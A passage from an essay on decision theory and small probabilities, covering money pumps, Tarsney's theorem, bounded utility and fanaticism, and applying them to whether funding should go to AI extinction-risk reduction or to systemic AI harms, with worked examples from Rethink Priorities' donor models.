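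Someone who denies transitivity can like every trade and still prefer the starting point to the end, but their preferences then run in a circle, which exposes them to another money pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that foreseeing the loss is not enough to protect them. An earlier pump worked against people who reason backwards from their last choice, but only if they still expected to choose rationally after acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid that assumption by using problems in which the rational choice, reasoning backwards, is always to end the game at once.

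### Cibinel's dilemma

Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a way to tell harmless cases, such as the lottery with ten million tickets, from Pascal's muggings. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such procedure is either as fanatical as maximizing expected value or leads to circular preferences.

Tail discounting illustrates the fanatical side of the dilemma, because it handles the lottery well but counts small changes to larger probabilities in full. If there is a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives, and a programme would raise that chance by 10⁻²², a tail discounter with a threshold of one in a million values the programme at 10³⁰ lives, the same as its expected value. This is Bostrom's calculation, to which critics of inflated stakes object.

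To avoid this, a rule has to ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities, and that can make its rankings circular. In the table below, the three states are equally likely, and the numbers are lives saved, in tens of thousands. For simplicity, suppose someone ignores any advantage that an option has in only one of the three states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
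| Plan 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Plan 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Plan 2 is better than Plan 1 in two states, so this person prefers it and ignores the large loss in State 1. For the same reason they prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2 and Plan 4 to Plan 3. But Plan 4 saves 30,000 people for certain and Plan 1 saves 40,000, so they must also prefer Plan 1 to Plan 4, which makes their preferences cyclic.

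### Tarsney's theorem

Tarsney shows that the problem extends beyond Nicolausian discounting. He considers a full anti-fanaticism that covers small differences in probability as well as small probabilities. It requires that for some sure improvement and some small probability, you always prefer the improvement to moving that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. The preference must hold however much better the second outcome is and whatever the baseline probability.

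This conflicts with three principles.

- Any outcome can be made better, and any outcome can be made worse.
- If one outcome is better than another, you should prefer the better one for certain to the worse one for certain.
- Preferences should not run in a circle.

The proof uses the same table of plans, with more states. Suppose the anti-fanatic disregards shifts in probability of one in a million or less. Take a million equally likely states and a plan that gives 1,000,001 units of the sure improvement in each. At every step, add one unit in all the states except one, and take away a million units in the remaining state, choosing a different state each time. The anti-fanatic must prefer the plan after each step to the plan before it, because the step brings a small gain in all but one state at the cost of a one-in-a-million shift towards something much worse. After a million steps, each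 state has gained 999,999 units and lost a million, so the plan now gives a million units in every state, one fewer than at the start. The anti-fanatic therefore prefers each plan to the one before, but must also prefer the first plan to the last. A mirror-image argument applies to losses.

Each unit only has to represent some improvement, such as a slightly longer happy life. It doesn't have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, so limiting the numerical value of outcomes doesn't block the proof.

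Tarsney thinks the ban on circles is the only one of these principles that anyone could plausibly deny. The circles may be very long, which makes them hard to exploit. Someone who ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ can avoid any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. He still considers allowing circles a serious drawback.

He also describes a rule called quantile discounting. It orders each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options at every percentile. If one option is ahead over a very small range of percentiles and the other is ahead over nearly all the rest, the rule ignores the small range. Suppose a programme would subtract one in a billion from a 1% risk of extinction, and the alternative is a sure benefit. The programme is ahead over only one billionth of the range, so the sure benefit ranks higher however many future lives are at stake. This is the result that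 someone who objects to tiny differences wants, but they must again accept circular rankings to get it.

### Long shots under bounded utility

Bounded utility never produces circular preferences, so by Tarsney's theorem it can't be fully anti-fanatical. It falls short because its ceiling also reduces the value of sure benefits. If humanity will probably have a very good future, the world will probably end up near the ceiling, where an extra benefit adds almost nothing.

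The effect can be large. Suppose 10 billion more people will live if humanity dies out soon, and 10¹⁶ if it doesn't. Suppose also that the value of n lives is C × n / (C + n), the gradual limit described earlier, with a ceiling C of 10¹² lives. The table compares a sure benefit of 10,000 lives with a reduction in the risk of extinction.

| Baseline risk of extinction | Value of the sure benefit | Cut in the risk that is worth as much |
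|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 lives | 1 in 200 million |
| 1% | 98 lives | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 life | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 lives | 1 in 100 trillion |

Expected value with no ceiling would require a cut of about one in a trillion at every baseline. Bounded utility requires a cut 5,000 times larger when the baseline risk is 50%, the same cut when it is one in 10,000, and a cut 100 times smaller when it is one in a million. In that last case it is more fanatical than expected value. If the ceiling were 100 times higher, the two would already match at a baseline of 1%. So whether bounded utility keeps someone from favoring long shots depends on the ceiling and on how safe they think the world already is. Tail discounting matches expected value at any baseline outside the tails.

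Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which the past was dreadful. The utopians can choose a modest benefit for everyone alive if the past was good, or for only a few people if it was dreadful. Bounded utility may favour the second option, based on a theory that hardly anyone believes, because if the past was good, the world is already near the upper limit of value and nothing the utopians do matters much.

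Treating all sufficiently good outcomes as exactly equal would make bounded utility almost fully anti-fanatical. Tarsney's example is a rule that gives no extra weight to anything better than a trillion people living long, happy lives. Under that rule, saving another life in a world that good would count for nothing in decisions, which he finds implausible.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson shows that the alternatives to fanaticism are awkward, and he also derives fanaticism from principles that many anti-fanatics accept. Kosonen gives a simple derivation of this kind, which begins with a distant planet that nobody here can affect.

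Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. The planet has a 10% chance of being empty and a 9% chance of each population from one to ten. Your gamble succeeds exactly when the planet is empty. The table gives the probability of each total, counting the lives you save and the lives on the planet.

| Total lives | Saving one for certain | Taking the 10% chance |
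|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Taking the chance is clearly better here, since its only effect is to move one percentage point of probability from a total of one life to a total of 11. But you can't influence the planet, and it seems absurd for its population to affect which of your options is better. If it shouldn't, the 10% chance is better even without the planet. The same argument works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 people, with up to a million people on the planet, and for any smaller probability with a large enough prize.

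Wilkinson's main argument takes into account the good that exists elsewhere, independent of our choice. Kosonen explains that if we are uncertain in the right way about how much of this background good there is, a long shot with a big enough prize gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given total as the sure good does. The long shot is then better with the background included, so there must be something we could learn about the background such that the long shot would still be better after we learned it. But a known fact about a distant place shouldn't change how we rank our options, so the long shot must be better without the background too.

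Anti-fanatics have to reject one of these steps. They could say that distant facts matter, but then a donor might have to find out about life in other galaxies before choosing between bednets and AI safety. Bounded utility functions have this consequence, because the value of helping someone here depends on how close the universe's total value already is to the upper bound.

People who are merely unsure about fanaticism face another argument. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that someone combines rival moral theories as they would combine rival predictions, by weighting them. Take the earlier choice between saving 10,000 people for certain and a long shot worth 1,000 lives under a ceiling of 10¹² and 10 million with no limit. Giving the limited theory 99% of the weight and the unlimited theory 1% values the long shot at

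0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 ≈ 101,000 lives,

or about ten times the sure option. Any weight above zero has the same effect once the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this may be a reason to reject the method instead of accepting fanaticism. Someone could follow whichever theory they think most likely to be true, though then a small change in confidence could reverse all their decisions.

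### Trouble for fanatics

The arguments for fanaticism rely on principles that aren't all consistent with one another. According to Kosonen, the philosopher Jeffrey Russell found that the principle that events on distant planets never matter can't hold in general. His example is a St Petersburg game that pays out in happy lives, starting at two and doubling with each toss. A reduced game with the same odds creates one life fewer for every outcome, so it is worse. Under the principle, two full games, one here and one far away, should be better than two reduced ones.

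But the games can be linked so that this is false. The same coin settles both full games, and a penny toss decides between two outcomes for the reduced ones. If the penny lands heads, the near reduced game creates one life and the far one creates one less than twice the full game's number. If it lands tails, the results are swapped. Each reduced game has its usual odds, but together they always create twice the full game's number, as many lives as the two full games.

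A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principle to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes, since the argument needs only those cases. Russell replies that the principle rests on the idea that what we can't affect shouldn't matter, and that this idea gives no reason for the restriction.

With Yoaav Isaacs, Russell also found a money pump against fanatics. Kosonen's version begins with a sweetened St Petersburg game, which always creates one more life than the full game. You own a ticket for it, and once you know the result, you can pay $100 to swap it for a ticket to a new full game. A fanatic values an unplayed game above any finite number of lives, so they will swap whatever the result is. Before the game, they can foresee ending up $100 poorer with a ticket for a worse game, so they pay $50 to prevent the offer. Like the minister with the two coins, they have paid for something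 they could have had for free by refusing the swap.

This money pump needs a game with no upper limit on its prizes. Someone could avoid the pump by giving such games a probability of zero, but Kosonen objects that probabilities should be based on evidence, not convenience.

Beckstead and Thomas add that fanatics about finite prizes also become fanatics about infinite ones. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still, which leads back to Pascal's original wager. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a wonderful finite society, but if they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value, and continue even as their hopes shrank.

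The two philosophers think that today's decisions might not change much, since protecting humanity's long-term future may also be the best way to seek infinite value. But the reasons for those decisions would change. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value, with lung cancer only a minor consideration.

### Incomplete preferences

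Tarsney's theorem is an argument against anti-fanaticism, but it does not establish fanaticism. To derive even a weak form of fanaticism, he has to assume that preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that for any two options you either prefer one or are indifferent. Bounded utility satisfies this weak form. He is inclined to reject completeness, and he recommends leaving some long shots unranked against sure goods.

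At first, your only settled preference among the four plans is for Plan 1 over Plan 4, because 40,000 lives are better than 30,000. You may swap Plan 1 for Plan 2 if you now rank Plan 2 at least as high as Plan 1, and then swap Plan 2 for Plan 3 on the same terms. You must then refuse Plan 4, because you rank Plan 3 at least as high as Plan 1, and Plan 1 above Plan 4. This lets you act like an anti-fanatic for as long as possible while avoiding a certain loss.

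Plan 3 saves only 20,000 people in two of the three states, half as many as Plan 1, so you have not avoided a probable loss. With a million states, the same policy would let you take 999,999 steps. You would almost certainly end up two units below your starting point, with a one-in-a-million chance of ending up 999,999 units above it. Tarsney concedes that following anti-fanaticism this far may be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

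His proposal also makes the right choice depend on past choices. If two governments with the same evidence and values faced the same decision, one might be free to choose a sure benefit while the other's earlier decisions committed it to reducing a tiny risk.

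## Ranking catastrophe against systemic harms under each rule

Whether Option C or Option S ranks first depends on how much C lowers the probability of extinction, on whose lives count and, in some cases, on the discounting rule. S prevents systemic harm equal to 10,000 lives for certain. In the examples so far, C lowered the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, but estimates of what such programmes achieve differ enormously, so the table also includes two much smaller reductions. Each cell names the better option, with C's expected number of lives saved in brackets where nothing is discounted. The threshold applies to differences in probability, as in state discounting.

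| Reduction in probability from C | Present people, no discounting | Present people, one-in-a-million threshold | 10¹⁶ future lives, no discounting | 10¹⁶ future lives, one-in-a-million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | C (80,000) | C | C (10¹¹) | C |
| 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | S (80) | S | C (10⁸) | S |
| 10⁻¹² (1 in a trillion) | S (0.008) | S | Tie (10,000) | S |

Someone who counts only present people ranks S first whenever C's reduction is below 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 in a million. Adding a rule that ignores reductions below one in a million never changes her ranking, because she already ranks S first for all of them.

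Counting 10¹⁶ future lives moves the break-even point to 10,000 ÷ 10¹⁶, or one in a trillion. Discounting then reverses the ranking only for reductions between one in a trillion and one in a million. S ranks higher for smaller reductions and C for larger ones, with or without discounting.

Likewise, any threshold can reverse the order only if it is higher than the break-even point, meaning that the threshold multiplied by the number of lives at stake exceeds 10,000. Monton's threshold of about one in 2 quadrillion therefore makes no difference with 10¹⁶ lives. It would start to matter at about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives, so it could affect someone who accepted Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴.

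C's original reduction of one in 100,000 is above the band, and a government would have to set its threshold higher than that to put S first. Of the proposed thresholds, only Buffon's is high enough. But a government that applied Buffon's threshold to differences would treat C as worthless and refuse to spend even $1,000 on it, although C would save an expected 80,000 people now alive.

### The other rules and a lower baseline

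The next table compares state discounting with the other rules, using 10¹⁶ future lives, a probability threshold of one in a million, and a ceiling of 10¹² lives for bounded utility. In the last column, the baseline probability is one in 10 million. C removes a thousandth of it, as in the original example, so the reduction is one in 10 billion.

| Rule | Baseline 1%, reduction 10⁻⁵ | Baseline 1%, reduction 10⁻⁸ | Baseline 10⁻⁷, reduction 10⁻¹⁰ |
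|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | C | C | C |
| Nicolausian or tail discounting | C | C | S |
| State discounting | C | S | S |
| Bounded utility, ceiling on what the choice adds | C | Tie | S |
| Bounded utility, gradual ceiling on the total value of the world | C | C | C |

With a baseline of 1%, tail discounting doesn't affect C, since neither extinction nor survival is in a tail. At a baseline of one in 10 million, extinction is in the tail and S ranks first. Critics who say that the probability of catastrophe is tiny have this case in mind, and their objection works here. But it requires a baseline 38,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

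If only present lives count, the low baseline risk decides the ranking without any discounting. A programme that removed the whole risk would save only 800 people in expectation, and removing a thousandth of it would save fewer than one.

The two versions of bounded utility disagree because a ceiling on the value of the whole world also shrinks the sure benefit when humanity will probably survive. At a baseline risk of one in 10 million, a reduction of about one in a quadrillion would make C match S. Someone who adopts bounded utility to avoid long shots therefore needs to know which version they are using.

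Normalcy-based discounting doesn't fit in the table because its result depends on whether extinction from AI would need a special explanation. People who see AI as a controllable tool would probably say yes, while those who expect advanced systems to develop their own drives would probably say no, so each side would keep the ranking it started with. Knowledge-based discounting helps a critic less than it seems to, since a minister who puts the baseline at 1% would find it hard to claim that she knows extinction won't happen.

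### Premises that would put systemic harms first

Discounting is only one way to rank S first, and often not the easiest. Each row of the table below changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Original value | S wins on present lives if it is | S wins with 10¹⁶ future lives if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability of extinction | 1% | below 0.125% | below 1 in a billion |
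| Share of the risk that C removes | 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 8,000 | below 1 in 10 billion |
| Lives that S saves | 10,000 | above 80,000 | above 100 billion |

When only present lives count, ordinary disagreements about the estimates can erase C's lead over S. C starts out worth eight times as much as S, so the two options would tie if a critic halved the baseline, halved the share of the risk that C removes and doubled the value of S. None of these changes is extreme, given how far apart the estimates are. Changing the baseline alone would produce a tie only if it fell to an eighth of its starting value. With the superforecasters' baseline of 0.38% and the same share, C still saves about 30,000 present lives.

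If the systemic programme instead saved a million lives, 100 times as many as before, it would cost $1,000 per life and be four times as cost-effective as bednets. That would be ambitious for a billion dollars but not absurd for a law that affects a whole country. Counting only present lives, S's million now far exceeds C's 80,000. Counting future lives as well, C at its original reduction is still 100,000 times ahead, and the break-even reduction rises only from one in a trillion to one in 10 billion. A one-in-a-million threshold would then reverse the order for reductions between one in 10 billion and one in a million, a narrower band than before.

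The 100 billion lives in the last row are more than 12 times the number of people alive. S can't save that many unless its benefits also last. If S improved future lives by an average of one part in 100,000, that would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹¹ lives, the same as C. Someone who thinks that how society handles inequality and concentrated power now will shape its institutions for centuries could believe this. But then the case for S also rests on a tiny effect on each of an enormous number of future people, so a critic of inflated stakes can't use it comfortably.

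Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking depends on empirical premises like these. They make it conditional on AI being normal technology, which lowers the baseline, and they doubt that restrictions would achieve much, which lowers the share. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they add that drastic interventions would make things much worse if they were designed on the assumption that superintelligent AI would be hard to control and that assumption is false. C might then add to the harms that S is meant to prevent. On present lives C leads by 70,000, so side effects worth more than that many lives would cancel its advantage. A licensing system might plausibly do that much harm, but spending a billion dollars on safety research probably wouldn't.

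None of these premises requires a view about Pascal's wager. A critic who holds them can rank S first by expected value.

### Studies of risk attitudes and the ranking of causes

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises donors, has compared causes under different attitudes to risk. Its comparisons show how much the ranking of work on extinction can change with the attitude chosen, but they do not include systemic harms from AI.

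Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, distinguishes three things a cautious donor might dislike: the worst states of the world, which she would give extra weight to preventing; spending money that does no good or does harm; and ambiguity, meaning choices where nobody knows the probabilities. Duffy modelled each attitude and applied it to donations to existential risk projects, animal welfare and global health.

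The existential risk projects were either "risky" or "conservative". Risky projects have a higher expected value but are less likely to have any effect, and their effect is less certain to be good. Conservative projects are the reverse. Duffy used two assumptions about how long the benefits last, 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table gives some of her scores at moderate levels of risk aversion, and the ambiguity columns use the stronger of her two settings. A score is roughly the number of zeros in the value per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units and 4 at least 10,000. A negative score means the donation is worse than nothing. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the units differ between columns.

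| Donation | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity about the difference made | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, 10,000+ years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative project, 10,000+ years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky project, 100+ years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative project, 100+ years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
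| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of risk aversion on the ranking depends on its type. A donor who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes still ranks existential risk projects highest. A donor who dislikes ambiguity rejects the risky projects but still ranks the conservative ones level with bednets or well above them. Only a donor averse to making no difference ranks every existential risk project below doing nothing.

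On Duffy's model, even mild risk aversion is enough to rule out donating to any of the existential risk projects she considered. Imagine a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. By expected value, the gamble is worth taking if its probability is above 1%. If you would want at least 3%, as many sensible people would, you are already risk-averse enough for the model to reject all of those projects.

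The result looks like a victory for discounting small probabilities, but much of it comes from the chance of doing harm. Duffy's model gives extra weight to a donation's worst results. If a donation could only help or do nothing, its worst result would be zero, and no extra weight on zero could make its score negative. A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that a donor replaces each probability p of doing at least so much good with p to the power 1.313. This turns 3% into 1%, which matches the choice above. C's one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction becomes

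(10⁻⁵)^1.313 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

If only present people count, C is then worth about 2,200 lives, so S ranks higher. If 10¹⁶ future people also count, C is worth 2.7 billion lives and ranks higher. C might also have a small chance of causing the catastrophe. The formula shrinks the chance of success nearly fortyfold and slightly enlarges the chance of harm, so C becomes worse than doing nothing once its chance of causing a catastrophe is above about one in 5 million, a fiftieth of its chance of preventing one. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of future lives, because that number multiplies both the benefit and the harm. A donor with this attitude would therefore care most about how sure she can be that an AI safety project won't backfire.

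Duffy warns that many of her inputs are guesses. She also leaves out diminishing returns and indirect effects, and considers only a single moment of giving. The existential risk projects are general types, so their scores are weak evidence about AI in particular.

### The 2026 model

Rethink Priorities has since built a larger model that uses a donor's own values to calculate a recommended division of their money. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* includes an example in which $10 million goes to a donor's best option. The donor cares only about humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of the weight of effects in the next five. All the money goes to a biosecurity fund if she uses expected value, but to the charity evaluator GiveWell if she distrusts the most optimistic scenarios and keeps her other values the same.

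| Fund | Score by expected value | Score if sceptical of the upside |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The sceptical setting works on thousands or more simulations of what each fund might achieve. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the formula. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, the weight at percentile p is

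e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5)),

which falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to practically nothing at the 99.9th. Any benefit that turns up in fewer than one simulation in 1,000 therefore counts for nothing. That is 10 times Buffon's threshold and 1,000 times the one in a million used above, although the two aren't quite the same thing, since the simulations vary according to doubts about the inputs as well as chance.

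The setting also discards the best results and keeps the worst, whereas tail discounting discards both. This is why the scores for catastrophic risk funds turn negative instead of falling to zero. Someone who thinks speculative benefits deserve no weight needs a separate reason to give speculative harms full weight. A donor might have one, such as a duty not to make things worse, and another of the model's settings multiplies every harm by five. With that setting alone, C would be worse than nothing if its chance of causing a catastrophe were more than a fifth of its chance of preventing one.

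Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 97.5% cut-off is a judgement call and that a different one would have produced different results. Its other settings include a "wash-out" factor, for the possibility that effects fade or that the future is smaller than expected, and a "cluelessness" factor, which lets a donor leave out periods for which nobody can tell whether the effects are good or bad. Either can have the same effect as discounting in the two-option example. Leaving out the distant future gives the results in the present-people columns. For a reduction of 10⁻⁸, S would come first if a donor believed that more than 99.99% of the 10¹⁶ future lives would wash out. For the original 10⁻⁵, C comes first at any level of wash-out because it ranks higher even when only present lives count.

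The settings can easily matter more than the evidence about the charities. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, attitudes to risk, views on cluelessness and the moral weight of animals are at least as important as cost-effectiveness in deciding where to give. A reader of the fund's launch announcement worried that the researchers' prior interests could affect the results, since the model might contain hundreds of subjective decisions. Rethink Priorities replied that it publishes its assumptions because no organisation in its field is unbiased.

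### Combining attitudes to risk

Few donors are certain that one attitude to risk is correct. In the Donor Compass example, a donor has 80% confidence in the sceptical setting and 20% in expected value. If she splits the $10 million in proportion to her confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity $2 million. If she averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still astronomical. This is Beckstead and Thomas's problem with weighting moral theories, applied to allocating money.

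If the donor averages the published scores under expected value and the sceptical setting, weighted by her confidence in each, the biosecurity fund has a positive average when she gives expected value more than about 4% of her confidence. The AI fund needs more than 96%, because its loss under the sceptical setting is about 25 times its gain under expected value. In the walkthrough's six examples, the AI fund receives nothing, even from donors who maximize expected value. Very large stakes evidently don't guarantee that AI comes first, since other extinction risks have the same stakes.

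These figures are fragile. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports less confidence in its division of money among catastrophic risks than in its other results, because the division depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how dangerous each risk is. The model still has real consequences, as Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round.

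The government could also split the money. Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. A government that put half a billion dollars into each of S and C would also benefit if the best projects in each were funded first. A threshold of one in a million would complicate this. If C's effect were proportional to its funding, half the money would still achieve a reduction of one in 200,000, which would count, but with less than a tenth of the money the reduction would fall below the threshold and count for nothing.

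### Applying the rule to systemic harms

The two-option example favors S by treating its benefit as certain. Some work on systemic harms is close to certain to help, such as income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. But preventing democratic decline usually means trying to influence an election, a court or a law, and most attempts make no difference.

Rethink Priorities' model doesn't cover democracy protection yet, but Duffy's study included a comparable case from global health. A campaign for road safety laws, with about a 24% chance of success, is roughly as cost-effective as bednets by expected value. Low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut its relative value by at least half. A campaign for a law against AI surveillance would presumably lose value in the same way, and most campaigns are less likely to succeed than the road safety one.

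A hypothetical programme, D, costs a billion dollars and lowers the chance that a large democracy collapses from 10% to 9.9%. If a collapse would do as much harm as 10 million deaths, D's expected value is 10⁷ × 0.001 = 10,000 lives, the same as S. Its one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a collapse is well above a one-in-a-million threshold. Under Rethink Priorities' sceptical setting, D would be worth nothing, because its benefit would appear in only one simulation in 1,000.

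If 250,000 donors fund D with $4,000 each, every donor lowers the chance of collapse by one in 250 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same gift to AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in 25 billion. Someone who ignores differences in probability below one in a million has to ignore both. She can't use the rule to dismiss gifts to AI safety and still give to an election-monitoring group because democracy is at stake.

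A critic could reply that the estimates for democracy are better grounded because past collapses provide frequencies to start from, while no such frequencies exist for extinction from AI. This is a fair reason to shrink the AI estimate further, but it doesn't depend on how small the probability is.

That reply also fails for the most serious systemic harm, a lasting worldwide autocracy that uses AI to watch everyone and suppress opposition. There is no precedent or good estimate for a permanent global dictatorship. The Delphi study's figure for the centralization of power is little help, because the study's definition of catastrophe was much milder.

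Suppose that a permanent autocracy would halve the value of 10¹⁶ future lives, a loss equivalent to 5 × 10¹⁵ lives. A programme that lowers its probability by 10⁻⁸ has an expected value of 50 million lives, 5,000 times that of S. A rule that ignores probability differences below one in a million reduces this value to zero, as it does for extinction. If only present people count, the programme is worth 40 lives and ranks below S even without discounting small probabilities. Extinction and permanent autocracy therefore move up and down the ranking together. A critic who prioritises autocracy because it might last for centuries accepts that future people count, and needs another reason to exclude them when the danger is extinction.

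Discounting differences favours harms that can be reduced a little at a time. Income support for 100,000 people helps each of them almost regardless of what happens to the others, and every extra dollar does some visible good. Protecting a democracy is much more like preventing extinction, since both depend on changing the outcome of a large event. The rule therefore ranks some systemic harms below others, and may discard elections and surveillance laws along with AI catastrophe.

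### When discounting matters for donors

The strongest argument that discounting still changes the ranking is about individual donors. A government that can lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 is above most thresholds, but a donor whose $4,000 gift to AI safety lowers it by 4 × 10⁻¹¹ isn't. The same gift to bednets saves about one life. The AI safety gift saves 4 × 10⁻¹¹ × 8 billion = 0.32 present lives in expectation, so a donor who counts only present people would choose bednets even without discounting. If the donor also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the AI safety gift saves 400,000 lives in expectation, and bednets rank first only with some form of discounting or a much lower estimate of the lives saved.

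At the same rate, a donor would need to give $100 million to AI safety to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. A threshold at that level excludes nearly everyone who gives to AI safety, leaving only governments and the very largest foundations. Counting lifetime giving changes little, since $4,000 a year for 40 years would lower the probability by only about 1.6 in a billion.

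A gift of $1 million to programme D is enough to reach the one-in-a-million threshold. Between $1 million and $100 million, a gift to protect democracy therefore counts, but the same gift to AI safety does not. Discounting does put a systemic harm ahead of a catastrophic one in this range, though the range depends entirely on invented figures. D still isn't the best choice, because $1 million given to D saves 10 lives in expectation, while the same sum spent on bednets saves 250.

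The threshold is harder to defend at this scale. *In Defense of Timidity* starts with a threshold of one in a trillion but lets it move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, depending on the comparison, because "tiny" is vague, like "tall". Six feet is tall for most people but short for a professional basketball player. One of the paper's rules allows the threshold to move when an option just above it has a far smaller expected value than an option just below it.

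The paper's example of a negligible effect, the one-in-125-trillion reduction from a gift to pandemic prevention, is below the starting threshold but inside the range. With 10¹⁶ future lives, it is worth 80 lives in expectation, compared with one for bednets, so the rule about comparisons seems to allow a donor to count it. With Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴, it would be worth 8 billion. A donor who wants to reliably ignore such gifts needs a higher and firmer threshold, but would then face the problems with fixed thresholds that the range was meant to solve.

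A donor could instead express the attitude in Duffy's study and say that she doesn't want to give her money away for nothing. This needs no exact threshold, and it seems reasonable for someone spending her own savings. Tarsney's objection to caring about the difference one makes oneself is weaker against a person deciding how much to sacrifice than against a minister spending public money, since nobody has a duty to give away all they can.

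Careers are harder to place, because the two earlier estimates of what a career can achieve fall on opposite sides of a one-in-a-million threshold. The forum commenter's estimate of one in 20,000 is 50 times above it, while Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply about one in 10 million for a career that costs $10 million. For someone choosing a job, finding out which figure is closer to the truth for that job is more useful than choosing between discounting rules.
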